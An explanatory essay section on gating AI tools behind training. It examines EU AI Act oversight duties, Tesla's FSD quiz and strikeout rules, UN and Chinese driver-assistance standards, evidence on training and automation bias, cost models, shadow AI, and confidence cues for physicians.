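Stricter duties apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The legal category is narrower than the everyday meaning of "high-risk", so a general writing assistant does not fall into it just because a user could do harm with a wrong answer.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to supply these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

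The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but making people aware of the bias is a modest goal. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that instructions cannot prevent automation bias, so a provider could explain it perfectly in a manual and leave a hospital's error rate unchanged. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for placing the duty on providers without adequately addressing how a system's design and the context of its use contribute to the bias. For example, the company that sells an assistant doesn't decide how many patients a clinician sees in a shift. The paper also notes that a duty to make people aware of something is difficult to enforce.

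One part of Article 14 works like a lock. When a remote biometric identification system matches a person's face to a name, for example, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Like Carroll's word processor, the rule blocks an action, but lifting the block requires two people to check each match, rather than one person to have passed an earlier test. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

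*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, comes closest to requiring a competency gate. It obliges deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A company that assigned an untrained employee to oversee a hiring system would break this rule, so in effect the role is closed to people without training. But the article does not specify a test, pass mark or renewal date, or require the software to lock anyone out, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

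The article lists competence separately from training, so a certificate of attendance is evidence of training only. An employer who also had results from a test with seeded errors would have a stronger case that an overseer was competent, although the Act does not say that such a test would be enough. Support matters too, because a competent overseer who has 30 seconds for each decision may still miss errors.

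Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. There is no equivalent rule for suspending the access of an overseer whose checking has become careless.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved their deadlines to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product rules.

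Whether the EU should go further and require a certificate is debatable. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, advise against it for now. They report no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 calls for. They argue that corporate courses aim at productivity, while the law is about whether people understand how systems fail. Without a validated way to measure what people have learned, a certificate would encourage box-ticking and make untested courses look rigorous.

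They do want more than attendance from the people with the most responsibility. Under their three-tier framework, everyone gets awareness training, people who use AI at work are trained on their particular systems, and people who operate or oversee high-risk systems must have their competence assessed and documented. Employers would review that assessment at least once a year or when the system changes, which would avoid the problem of HMRC's permanent badge.

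The objection to certificates is convincing for AI literacy in general, because nobody has shown that a high score on a general test makes people better at rejecting wrong output. It is weaker for a hospital that tests clinicians with seeded errors from its own assistant, because those results can be interpreted without an agreed definition of AI literacy. The hospital would still need to check whether clinicians who pass catch more errors at work, and it could do that before making access depend on the result.

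## Driver assistance systems that require a tutorial and a quiz

Some cars have features that ordinary drivers can unlock only by passing a test. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake, change lanes and get through junctions on most roads, but drivers must watch a video and pass a quiz before Tesla unlocks it. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly and remains responsible for the car. It went on sale in the Netherlands, its first European market, in April 2026, as Stumpf reports in *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe*.

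A driver has far less time to catch an error than someone using a chatbot. A clinician can leave an AI summary on the screen while looking for the operation note. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres a second, so a driver who takes three seconds to realise that it isn't braking for a red light has travelled more than 80 metres. Drivers also can't check only a few outputs, because the car steers and brakes continuously and may make a mistake after an hour without one.

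City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a crash on an expressway in Jiangxi, China, in October 2025. A Changan car in assisted mode failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane and hit it, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Investigators named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes.

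One advantage cars have over chatbots is that a camera can detect when the driver is looking at a phone, and the car can respond within seconds, whereas a chatbot cannot detect whether anybody read its answer before acting on it.

### Tesla's video and quiz

The procedure in the owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, has four steps:

1. With the car in Park, the driver switches the feature on in the settings, reads a pop-up window and touches "I Understand".
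2. The driver opens the tutorial and watches the video.
3. A short quiz follows. Anyone who gets a question wrong has to take it again.
4. The feature becomes available once the driver has finished the video and passed the quiz.

According to Stumpf, the quiz has two questions. One asks the driver to pick the image in which Full Self-Driving is active, and the other asks whether the driver is responsible for safe operation while it is active. The tutorial mainly explains the controls and the display.

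The question about the image is more useful than it looks, because a driver who wrongly believes the car is steering itself can crash even when the system makes no error. The question about responsibility is much weaker. Few people would probably answer "no" after a safety video, and someone who sincerely accepts responsibility can still look at a phone ten minutes later. Drivers can also retake the quiz until they pass, so wrong guesses only delay them.

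Neither question is about what the system gets wrong, although the manual warns that drivers may need to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming traffic, in construction zones and at complex intersections, and that in rare cases the car may not stop properly for a stop sign or traffic light. The manual also says that drivers can press the accelerator lightly when the car hesitates, but warns that the car may not brake for obstacles while they are pressing it. That warning would make a particularly good question because the answer isn't obvious.

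Tesla could reply that drivers don't need to know where the system fails, because they should be watching it everywhere. In its manual, Tesla tells them never to predict whether the car will stop at an intersection. This approach differs from onboarding and makes sense for a machine that can kill someone within seconds. But it also requires drivers to stay constantly attentive to a system that is nearly always right, and research on complacency suggests that people are bad at this. Drivers who know that construction zones are risky could at least be especially alert in them.

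The manual also recommends that drivers practise switching the system off in a safe place without other road users. This optional practice is the closest the procedure comes to hands-on training.

### Losing access after five strikeouts

After the quiz, Tesla uses the cabin camera to monitor whether drivers' eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. A driver who keeps looking away gets a series of warnings. If the driver ignores them, the driver assistance system shuts off for the rest of the trip, which counts as a "strikeout". If the driver still doesn't take the wheel, the car sounds a continuous chime, switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

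A driver who gets five strikeouts loses access to Full Self-Driving and Autosteer, a simpler steering feature, for a week. Cruise control that adapts to traffic still works, as do the car's active safety features. Taking over from the system never counts against the driver, which is sensible because a driver who feared a penalty for intervening might wait too long.

Tesla forgives a strikeout if the driver goes three and a half days without another, so the suspension rule can miss drivers who are regularly inattentive. A driver who gets a strikeout every four days could get about 90 in a year without a suspension, even though each one means the driver ignored several warnings. Five strikeouts in one week would lead to a suspension.

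The manual doesn't mention having to repeat the tutorial or quiz after a suspension. Access returns with time, whether or not the driver has learned anything. Strikeouts also apply to the car, so if two people share a Tesla, one can lose the feature because of the other's inattention. The manual doesn't mention requiring each new driver to pass the quiz.

Even so, the strikeout rule, unlike the quiz, measures behaviour during normal use, including when drivers are tired, bored or late. But it only measures attention, and a driver can be looking at the road without noticing that the car has misjudged something. An organisation can test whether people notice mistakes by seeding errors in a document, but nobody can safely plant a steering error in a car on a public road.

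### The earlier Safety Score

In the United States, Tesla once chose users based on how they drove instead. From autumn 2021, owners who wanted a beta version of Full Self-Driving had to let the car record their driving, which Tesla converted into a Safety Score from 0 to 100. The original score counted hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, collision warnings, and how often Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, had shut off because the driver ignored its warnings. Tesla first admitted owners with perfect scores, then lowered the threshold, and in late 2022 opened the beta to everyone in North America who had bought the feature.

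A driver could get a perfect score without knowing anything about how Full Self-Driving fails. Most of the score came from ordinary driving, and someone who brakes gently and keeps a safe following distance may still be poor at supervising a machine. Only the forced shut-offs measured supervision directly. People could also drive carefully until they were admitted and then go back to their old habits.

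Still, days of recorded driving are harder to fake than an answer to a question about responsibility, and cautious drivers may well supervise the system carefully too. But if the beta's early users had few crashes, that could simply be because Tesla had picked careful drivers.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

To get approval in the Netherlands, Tesla had to meet *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), international rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) for systems that help with both steering and speed while the driver stays in charge. Stumpf describes the tutorial and quiz as a way to meet the regulation's requirement to educate drivers about the system.

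The original text is less demanding than that. The United Nations (2025) later notified countries of amendments. Under paragraph 5.6, manufacturers must provide free, easily accessible information in addition to the user manual, such as a document, video or website. It must explain the driver's responsibilities, what the system can and can't do, how to override it and what its warnings mean, in language a non-technical reader can follow. Manufacturers also must not describe the system in a way that would mislead customers about its limits.

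The regulation doesn't require drivers to read any of this material or complete training before the system can activate. It does require that the driver be in the seat with the belt fastened, that the attention monitoring and certain other safety systems be working, and that the system have found no dangerous fault and no sign that it is outside the conditions it was designed for. Manufacturers may add their own conditions, so they could require a quiz like Tesla's. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction that neither the regulation nor the approval authorities can guarantee that drivers review and understand the material.

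The regulation relies much more on watching the driver. At speeds above 10 km/h, a driver who looks away must get a warning within five seconds. A stronger warning must follow within another three seconds, and an instruction to take control within five seconds after that. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system must start bringing the car to a safe stop within ten seconds of the stronger warning. That could be 18 seconds after the driver looked away, and a car at 100 km/h travels 500 metres in that time. The warnings can end a long lapse in attention, but the car may reach a hazard such as a broken-down trailer before they do.

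UNECE also acknowledges that the monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement, such as the direction of the driver's gaze, but can't directly detect that the driver is thinking about something else. UNECE notes in the introduction that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less over time. Because this problem grows with use, information that a driver sees only once, before the first trip, does little to address it.

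### What China's standard requires

China has gone further with a mandatory standard for these systems, GB 47955-2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Li (2026) reports in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*. The standard will affect many people, since 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have had such a system.

Xu (2026) reports in *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范* that the final standard for combined driver assistance systems requires users to read the instructions and take training before they use the system, and to confirm periodically that they have read and understood the instructions.

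The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's September 2025 consultation draft, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), would prohibit the system from activating until it has established that the driver has completed the training and has confirmed reading and understanding the instructions. Each time the car starts, it would have to check the driver's training status through biometric identification or an account login. This would close the gap in Tesla's procedure for shared cars, unless drivers share their passwords.

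Drivers can confirm the instructions only while the car is stationary, and doing so takes at least two separate actions, such as a long press or a double tap. The car must ask again if 30 days pass without a confirmation. Requiring two actions prevents accidental taps, but a deliberate double tap is no better evidence of understanding than Tesla's "I Understand" button. The draft's chapter on user information doesn't specify the training's length or content, and it doesn't require a quiz, though a two-question tutorial might have been enough.

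The draft would also lock drivers out of the system for at least 30 minutes if their inattention makes the car stop itself, if they get three escalated warnings within half an hour, or if they twice have to be told to take control after ignoring requests to look at the road. The car would then have to prompt the driver to read and understand the instructions. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released, Clarifying Driver Responsibility* (2026) reports that a later draft, from April 2026, kept a temporary ban after repeated inattention. Tesla's Shanghai company was among the many firms that helped write it.

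| | Before the first use | After repeated inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla in the Netherlands | Video and quiz | No access for a week after five strikeouts |
| UN Regulation 171 (2024 text) | Information available, but no duty to read it | No access for the rest of the drive, at the latest after the system has had to respond to an unavailable driver more than once |
| China's September 2025 draft | Training, and confirmation of having read the instructions | No access for at least 30 minutes, then a prompt to read the instructions |

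### Whether educating drivers changes how they drive

Experiments suggest that teaching helps people understand and operate these systems. In *User Education in Automated Driving*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019) gave people an owner's manual, an interactive tutorial or only generic information before they used an automated car in a simulator. Both the manual and the tutorial improved people's understanding and handling of the system. With 24 participants across three groups, the study was too small to settle which of the two works better, so it is weak support for replacing a manual with a video.

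Catching a system's errors is different from operating it well, and results are mixed on whether knowing more about the system helps drivers catch them. In the simulator experiment *Should I take over?* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2019), detailed information about a partially automated car's abilities and limits did not help drivers decide when to take control. But in *Mapping drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control to performance* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2021), drivers who understood the cruise control better responded faster in some of the situations it couldn't handle. The results may differ because reading a description doesn't always produce understanding.

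*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) found that explicit instructions about an automated car's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent crashes. On a test track, 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Apparently they expected the car to deal with it.

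Those drivers would probably have passed Tesla's quiz, and a cabin camera would have rated them as attentive. A driver who knows that the system has limits and is watching the road can still fail to recognise when to brake. Practising with failures in a simulator might teach that skill better than a video, because the driver would have to act.

Drivers can also forget what they learned beforehand if nothing on the road reminds them of it. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people one of three descriptions of a cruise control system: a correct one, one that left out its problems, or one that included problems it didn't have. Everyone then drove with the same system three times over six weeks. Their beliefs moved towards the correct description, and they tended to forget problems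 they had read about but never encountered.

This was desirable for the invented problems, but a real failure that occurs once in 50,000 kilometres looks just like an invented one to somebody who has driven 2,000. This is a reason to repeat the lesson, as China will require drivers to do in a minimal form, and to include an example of the failure itself. Being honest about limits needn't put people off. Trust in the system grew among people who had received the correct description, while those who hadn't been told about the real problems steadily lost trust once they encountered them.

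None of these experiments tested Tesla's quiz. Tesla does not appear to have published figures on how many drivers fail it, or on whether those who take it crash less or pay more attention afterwards. Comparing crash rates before and after Tesla introduced the quiz in the Netherlands can't isolate its effect, because Dutch drivers got the feature and the quiz together.

Tesla could test fairly cheaply whether a longer quiz makes drivers more attentive, since its cars already record warnings and strikeouts. It could randomly give some new users the current quiz and others a longer one with clips of the system failing, then compare their warnings per 1,000 kilometres over the first six months. Warnings would show only whether drivers looked at the road, so to learn whether the longer quiz also helped drivers recognise errors sooner, researchers would need to put both groups in a simulator and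 have the simulated car fail to brake.

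## What locking a feature costs and when it is worth it

Locking a feature behind a course is justified only if the course changes users' behaviour enough to outweigh the drawbacks. For the employer, these include the cost of the course, the wait for the tool and problems that don't appear in a training budget, such as staff switching to an unapproved chatbot.

### What a course gains per use

A simple model compares the errors a course prevents with the correct output that users now reject:

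gain per use = *e* × Δ*w* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × Δ*c* × *v*

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, Δ*w* is the fall in acceptance of wrong outputs, and *L* is the loss from each wrong output a user accepts. Δ*c* is the fall in acceptance of correct outputs, and *v* is the value of a correct output to a user who accepts it.

Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time. After a training course, users accept 45% of its wrong outputs instead of 60%, and 90% of its correct ones instead of 95%. Each accepted correct output is worth $10. If an accepted error costs $200, the course prevents $1.50 of harm per use and loses about $0.48 of value, for a net gain of about $1.03. If the course costs $60, or about an hour of an employee's time, it pays for itself after 59 uses. If an accepted error costs only $50, the course prevents about $0.38 of harm per use, which is less than the value it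 loses, so it never pays for itself. The benefit and the loss are equal when an accepted error costs about $63.

Rejected correct answers matter this much because there are 19 correct answers for every wrong one. The Estonian lesson on ChatGPT lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 percentage points and of correct ones by 18. With those changes, an error would have to cost nearly $500 for the lesson to do more good than harm. An employer that wants to require training before unlocking a feature would need a different course.

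The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking. If trained users spend an extra minute on each output, and their time costs $60 an hour, the gain shrinks from $1.03 to less than three cents. The course then needs about 2,400 uses to pay for itself. Checking time is another reason to teach people where to look instead of telling them to be careful with everything.

### Training time and waiting

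Training a large workforce takes many hours. ITPro's *How to immerse your employees in AI training* reports that the design company Canva gave its more than 5,000 employees a week to explore AI, during which they logged more than 25,000 hours of learning, or about five hours each. HMRC's 90-minute course would take 75,000 hours in total if all 50,000 planned Copilot users completed it.

Users can lose more time waiting for a course than taking it. In a KPMG survey, Canadian workers said AI saved them an average of 55 minutes a day, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Half of Canadians think AI use should be mandatory at work*. At that rate, someone who waits two weeks for a 90-minute course loses more than nine hours. But people may overestimate how much time they save. HMRC's Copilot trial found a saving of 2–3% of the working week, or roughly 55 minutes. Someone who waited two weeks would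 then lose a little under two hours, still slightly more than the length of the course.

Delay is the easiest of these drawbacks to reduce, because an online course can be available on the day an employee asks for the tool. It is harder to avoid when the employee must first use the tool under supervision or attend a live class.

### People who never finish

Some people won't complete a course even when their employer requires it. UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, requires all full-time employees to take cybersecurity training every year. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) found that, on average, 83.7% were up to date at any given time, so about one in six were overdue. Most of them may have finished eventually, but if a feature had been locked until they did, they would have had to work without it in the meantime.

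Buprenorphine prescribing in the United States is a rare example of what happens when a training requirement is removed. Until 2021, physicians had to take an eight-hour course before they could prescribe the drug, an effective treatment for opioid addiction, and nurse practitioners and other advanced practitioners needed 24 hours of training. Critics said the course was a burden that kept patients from treatment. In April 2021 the government let clinicians skip it if they treated no more than 30 patients with the drug, and in December 2022 Congress abolished the special permission needed to prescribe it.

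Christine, Chahine and colleagues (2024), in *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements*, followed 33 communities in four states through the 2021 training exemption. A year later, the number of clinicians with permission to prescribe was 5% to 8% above the earlier trend in three states. In general, neither the number who prescribed nor the number of patients grew faster than before. Only 27% to 45% of the clinicians with permission used it. Permissions rose most in Kentucky, where state rules still required a course, so the exemption may not explain all the increase.

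Full abolition had a similar result. Associated Press (2024) reports that the number of prescribers was 27% higher at the end of 2023 than a year earlier, but the number of people filling prescriptions rose only about 2%. In Massachusetts, emergency physicians did not write more prescriptions after abolition than before, according to *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts*.

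This could reassure supporters of gates, because the people a course keeps out may mostly be people who wouldn't have done much with the permission anyway. In the KPMG survey, 36% of workers had received AI training but hadn't started using the tools, partly for lack of time. But the comparison with buprenorphine is loose, because a doctor who prescribes it needs patients who want it, while an office worker can find a use for a chatbot in minutes. The buprenorphine studies also don't show whether the course made prescribing safer, so we can't tell from them what anyone lost when it was removed.

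### Unapproved tools

An employee who can't open the approved assistant can usually open another one on a phone. AI that employees use without their employer's approval is commonly called *shadow AI*. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. Free public tools were more common than employer-provided ones (70% compared with 42%), 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

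This kind of use can defeat the purpose of a gate. The user still faces invented facts, has had no training, and may also paste confidential material into a public service, as Samsung employees did with source code in 2023. *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites an IBM study in which data breaches cost organisations with a lot of shadow AI an average of $670,000 more. The extra cost can't be attributed entirely to shadow AI, because an organisation that doesn't know which tools its staff use may have weak security in other ways.

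None of these surveys measures how much unapproved AI use results from training gates. Many employees have no approved tool to unlock. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that in a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, 76% used AI tools they had found themselves, and 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. For that 52%, an approved assistant behind a short course would be an improvement. Lack of training is also common. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* describes a survey of 6,000 employees in which a fifth to a third of workers used AI outside their IT department's control.

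Evidence from bans is more direct, though a ban gives people a much stronger reason to break the rules than a 90-minute course does. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight worked for companies that prohibited generative AI, and five of those eight admitted using it secretly. Some used a personal laptop so that nothing would show on the company's machine.

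The best protection against unapproved tools is probably an approved one that people can use while they wait for the locked feature. An HMRC employee who needs a quick draft, for example, can use the open Copilot Chat instead of an unapproved tool. The employer accepts some untrained use in return for being able to see it.

### Unequal access

A gate meant to take everyone the same time can take some people much longer. Screen readers, which blind people use to hear what is on a screen, present text one piece at a time, so Cha's participants couldn't glance between an AI answer and its source as sighted colleagues do. They couldn't detect some errors without asking a colleague, and they used AI partly to avoid asking.

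Accessibility affects every part of a gate. If the course doesn't work with a screen reader, it locks blind employees out of the tool. One participant already couldn't use an employer's in-house chatbot because it was inaccessible. A timed test with seeded errors would partly measure how quickly someone can move between two windows. Retests after an update may add to the burden, since participants said updates to AI products often broke accessibility and forced them to relearn the product.

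Extra time and an accessible course would solve part of this. Removing the gate wouldn't make checking easier. Cha's participants felt more vulnerable to hallucinations than their sighted colleagues, so they could gain more than most from training if it taught checks they could carry out.

Voluntary training can also widen gaps in AI use. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danish workers for *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024) and found that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. Women who faced a barrier most often cited a lack of training, while men more often cited employer restrictions or worries about confidential data. Yet Chicago Booth Review's *Which Workers Are Embracing AI?* reports that men were more likely to sign up when the researchers offered instructions.

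A required course in paid working hours could therefore narrow that gap, because it doesn't depend on who volunteers. A course that people must fit in around their work would widen it for those with no spare time, such as a nurse on a ward or a parent who can't stay late.

### Clicking through without learning

The UC San Diego study is the best large test of whether workplace training changes what employees do. Besides the annual course, the hospital sent more than 19,500 employees simulated phishing emails over eight months. These imitate messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link, so they work much like seeded errors. It randomly assigned employees to a control group, who saw only an error page after clicking, or to one of four groups who saw a training page.

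The training had a real but small effect. Averaged over the ten emails, about 13.8% of the control group and 12.0% of the training groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After statistical adjustment, training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of the control group fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about vacation policy.

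That result understates the training's effect on people who saw it, because only employees who clicked received any. But many who did see it ignored it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and users completed only 24% of all sessions.

A gate could force people to finish training, but that may not be enough to change their behavior. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed the mandatory annual course and how often they clicked. People who had finished within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue. Because everyone had to take the course, the study had no untrained group, and a course whose benefits lasted for years would produce the same result. That seems unlikely, because earlier studies found that security knowledge faded within months.

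Interactive training looks more promising. Employees who completed an interactive session, which required them to answer questions, had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't complete it. Employees who completed a static page did no better than those who didn't. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive lesson taught people something and didn't just attract careful employees. The evidence isn't conclusive, because answering every question takes more motivation than scrolling down a page, so the people who did it may have been more careful from the start.

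The phishing study is a useful warning for AI courses, but the situations differ. Attackers design phishing emails to get past trained people, whereas an AI assistant's errors don't adapt to the course. A clinician can check an AI summary against the chart, while the recipient of a convincing email may have nothing to check it against. The hospital's employees also kept their email whether or not they paid attention to the training. Making access to a tool depend on finishing a course gives people a reason to finish, but not to think about the material. The study counted only clicks on phishing emails, so it can't show whether training made people ignore legitimate ones.

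Supporters of gates can reply that users can't pass a test with seeded errors just by clicking through it. Someone who skips the lesson and still finds the errors didn't need the lesson.

### False assurance

In April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge in New York for a motion with citations that AI had invented. The firm already required its lawyers to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and it tracked and verified completion, according to the apology letter quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that the training repeatedly stressed hallucinations, including invented cases. In its manual, the firm told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything".

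The firm's second check, a review of the citations by lawyers, also missed the errors. A rival firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them. Sullivan & Cromwell then listed roughly 40 corrections across several documents, some of them for ordinary human mistakes, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026).

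One failure can't show that the gate was useless, because nobody knows how many invented cases the firm's trained lawyers caught before filing. The error may not even have come from a tool behind the gate. CNA's *Sullivan & Cromwell law firm apologizes for AI 'hallucinations' in court filing* reports that the letter didn't say which AI program produced it. But the case does show that completing a course guarantees little. The firm could prove that its lawyers had to take the training, yet the judge still received a motion with the error in it.

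False assurance does most harm when it leads an organisation to remove another safeguard. In the invented example, untrained users accept 60% of wrong outputs. If a second reader catches half of those, 30% get through. Trained users accept only 45%, but if the employer drops the second reader when it introduces the course, all of those get through. The number of harmful errors then rises by half, even though the course worked as intended. The sensible rule is to keep the second reader until tests with seeded errors show that trained users can do without one.

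### Blame when a trained user misses an error

A training record can also become evidence against the user. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can get the blame for an accident when they had only limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the human operator similarly takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation. For example, American regulations make airline pilots legally responsible for a flight even while software controls almost everything the plane does (Slate, *Why do blame humans when automation fails?*, 2016).

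A gate can make it easier to blame users for errors. Once a clinician has passed a course that teaches them to "always verify the output", a hospital or software company can describe any missed error as a failure to follow the training. That would be fair if the clinician had ten minutes to check the summary and never opened the chart, but not if the hospital had allowed only 30 seconds. Sullivan & Cromwell told the judge in its letter that its AI policies "were not followed", which puts the blame on people rather than the policies, although the partner who signed the letter also took responsibility for missing the errors.

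However, the maker doesn't keep responsibility by leaving out the training. According to the HRD report on employees who find their own AI tools, individuals without structured training have to work out for themselves how to use AI safely. Lawyers must also ensure that their filings are accurate, whether or not they have had training.

Test results could protect users. If 45 of 100 trained clinicians miss the same seeded error, a clinician who later misses a real one like it has good evidence that the problem lies in the tool or the workload. This works only if the hospital keeps the results and lets staff see them. A fair gate would also put duties on whoever deploys the system, such as telling users how often it fails and giving them enough time to check it.

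### Comparing four arrangements

Waiting, workarounds and people who never finish can all go into the model. For an employee who completes the course, the yearly gain from locking the whole tool, compared with having no gate, is

(*N* − *D*) × *g* − *D* × [(1 − *k*) × *V* + *k* × *x*] − *C*

*N* is the number of uses a year, *D* is the number of those uses that the wait blocks, *g* is the gain per use from the course, and *C* is the cost of the course. *V* is the value of an untrained use compared with doing the work by hand. A share *k* of blocked uses move to an unapproved tool, which is just as useful but adds an expected cost of *x* from leaked data.

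Suppose an employee uses the assistant 250 times a year and waits two weeks for the course, which blocks ten uses. At $200 per error, an untrained use brings $9.03 in accepted correct output and loses $6.00 to accepted errors, so *V* is about $3.03. If the employee moves 30% of the blocked uses to another tool and each adds $5 in expected losses from leaks, the wait costs about $36. The yearly gain is then $246 − $36 − $60 = $150.

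An employee who never finishes the course costs the employer about $904 a year in lost work and leaks. If 5% of staff never finish, the average gain falls from $150 to $97 per employee. If more than 14% never finish, the full lock is worse than no gate. A manager might therefore gain more by getting the last few people to finish than by improving the course slightly.

To compare a full lock with a partial one, suppose that half of the uses are drafts, where an error costs $50, and half are actions such as sending a message, where an error costs $350. The average error still costs $200. Suppose also that 95% of staff finish the course if any use is locked until they do, and 70% finish if nothing is. The "better course" in the table cuts acceptance of wrong output from 60% to 30% without making users reject more correct output.

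| Yearly gain per employee, compared with no gate | Original course | Better course | Original course, every error costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lock | $97 | $547 | −$229 |
| Lock on actions only | $172 | $622 | −$154 |
| Training alongside use, no lock | $130 | $462 | −$59 |
| No gate | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The partial lock does best when actions are risky because it keeps drafts available to everyone, including people who never finish the course. Training alongside use beats the full lock with the original course but not with the better one, because making sure that everyone takes a course is worth more when the course is more effective. The lock adds little if people would take the course anyway, and training alongside use does better than the partial lock once about 92% of staff finish without being forced to. When every error costs little, all three arrangements lose money, and the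 full lock loses the most.

Unless the aim is to get people to finish the course, blocking a feature while they wait makes sense only when untrained use does more harm than good and training reverses that. In these invented figures, the original course meets both conditions only when an error costs between about $301 and $380. Below that range, employees lose useful work while they wait. Above it, even trained users do more harm than good, and the employer should keep the feature off for everyone until the system improves. The better course raises the upper limit to about $602. With a weak course, a lock is therefore right for very few features, however dangerous their errors are.

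## Help at the moment of use compared with training beforehand

A training course ends before the user sees the answer that needs checking. Someone who has learned that an assistant is wrong 5% of the time still has to guess which answers are wrong. Help at the moment of use appears next to the answer, so it can single out a particular one.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a warning light comes on for 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The light flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones. A user who checks only those 135 answers can find 40 errors, while someone who checks 135 answers at random would find about seven. Lessons on where a model fails can also narrow the search, but the user has to remember the lesson and recognise a case where it applies on a busy day. With a light, the user only has to notice it, open the chart and know what to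 look for.

### A traffic light for physicians

In the 2025 trial, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Qazi's team then tested help during use in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had at least 10 hours of AI training. The physicians worked through six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

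The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, and a rating and traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light. It was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. The usual safety warnings stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

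Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in graded the diagnostic reasoning. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). That is about half of the 14-point drop in physicians' scores that flawed advice caused in the 2025 trial, though the interval includes a gain too small to matter much.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three flawed recommendations, physicians scored about 15 points higher on those. But because half the recommendations were wrong, physicians could also have raised their average by becoming warier of all of them. The same wariness might lower their average on a ward where ChatGPT is usually right. The accuracy figure is also in effect a one-line lesson about the model, and the trial tested it only together with the light, so the results can't separate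 the light's effect from that of the lesson.

The light may be less reliable outside the trial. In the trial, GPT-5.1 rated errors that the researchers had introduced. It may remain confident in its own mistakes when it rates them, and the other two models may share the misconception. The rule for green is also so strict that ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% produce an orange light. Staff who see orange beside most correct answers may soon ignore it.

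### When the signal is wrong

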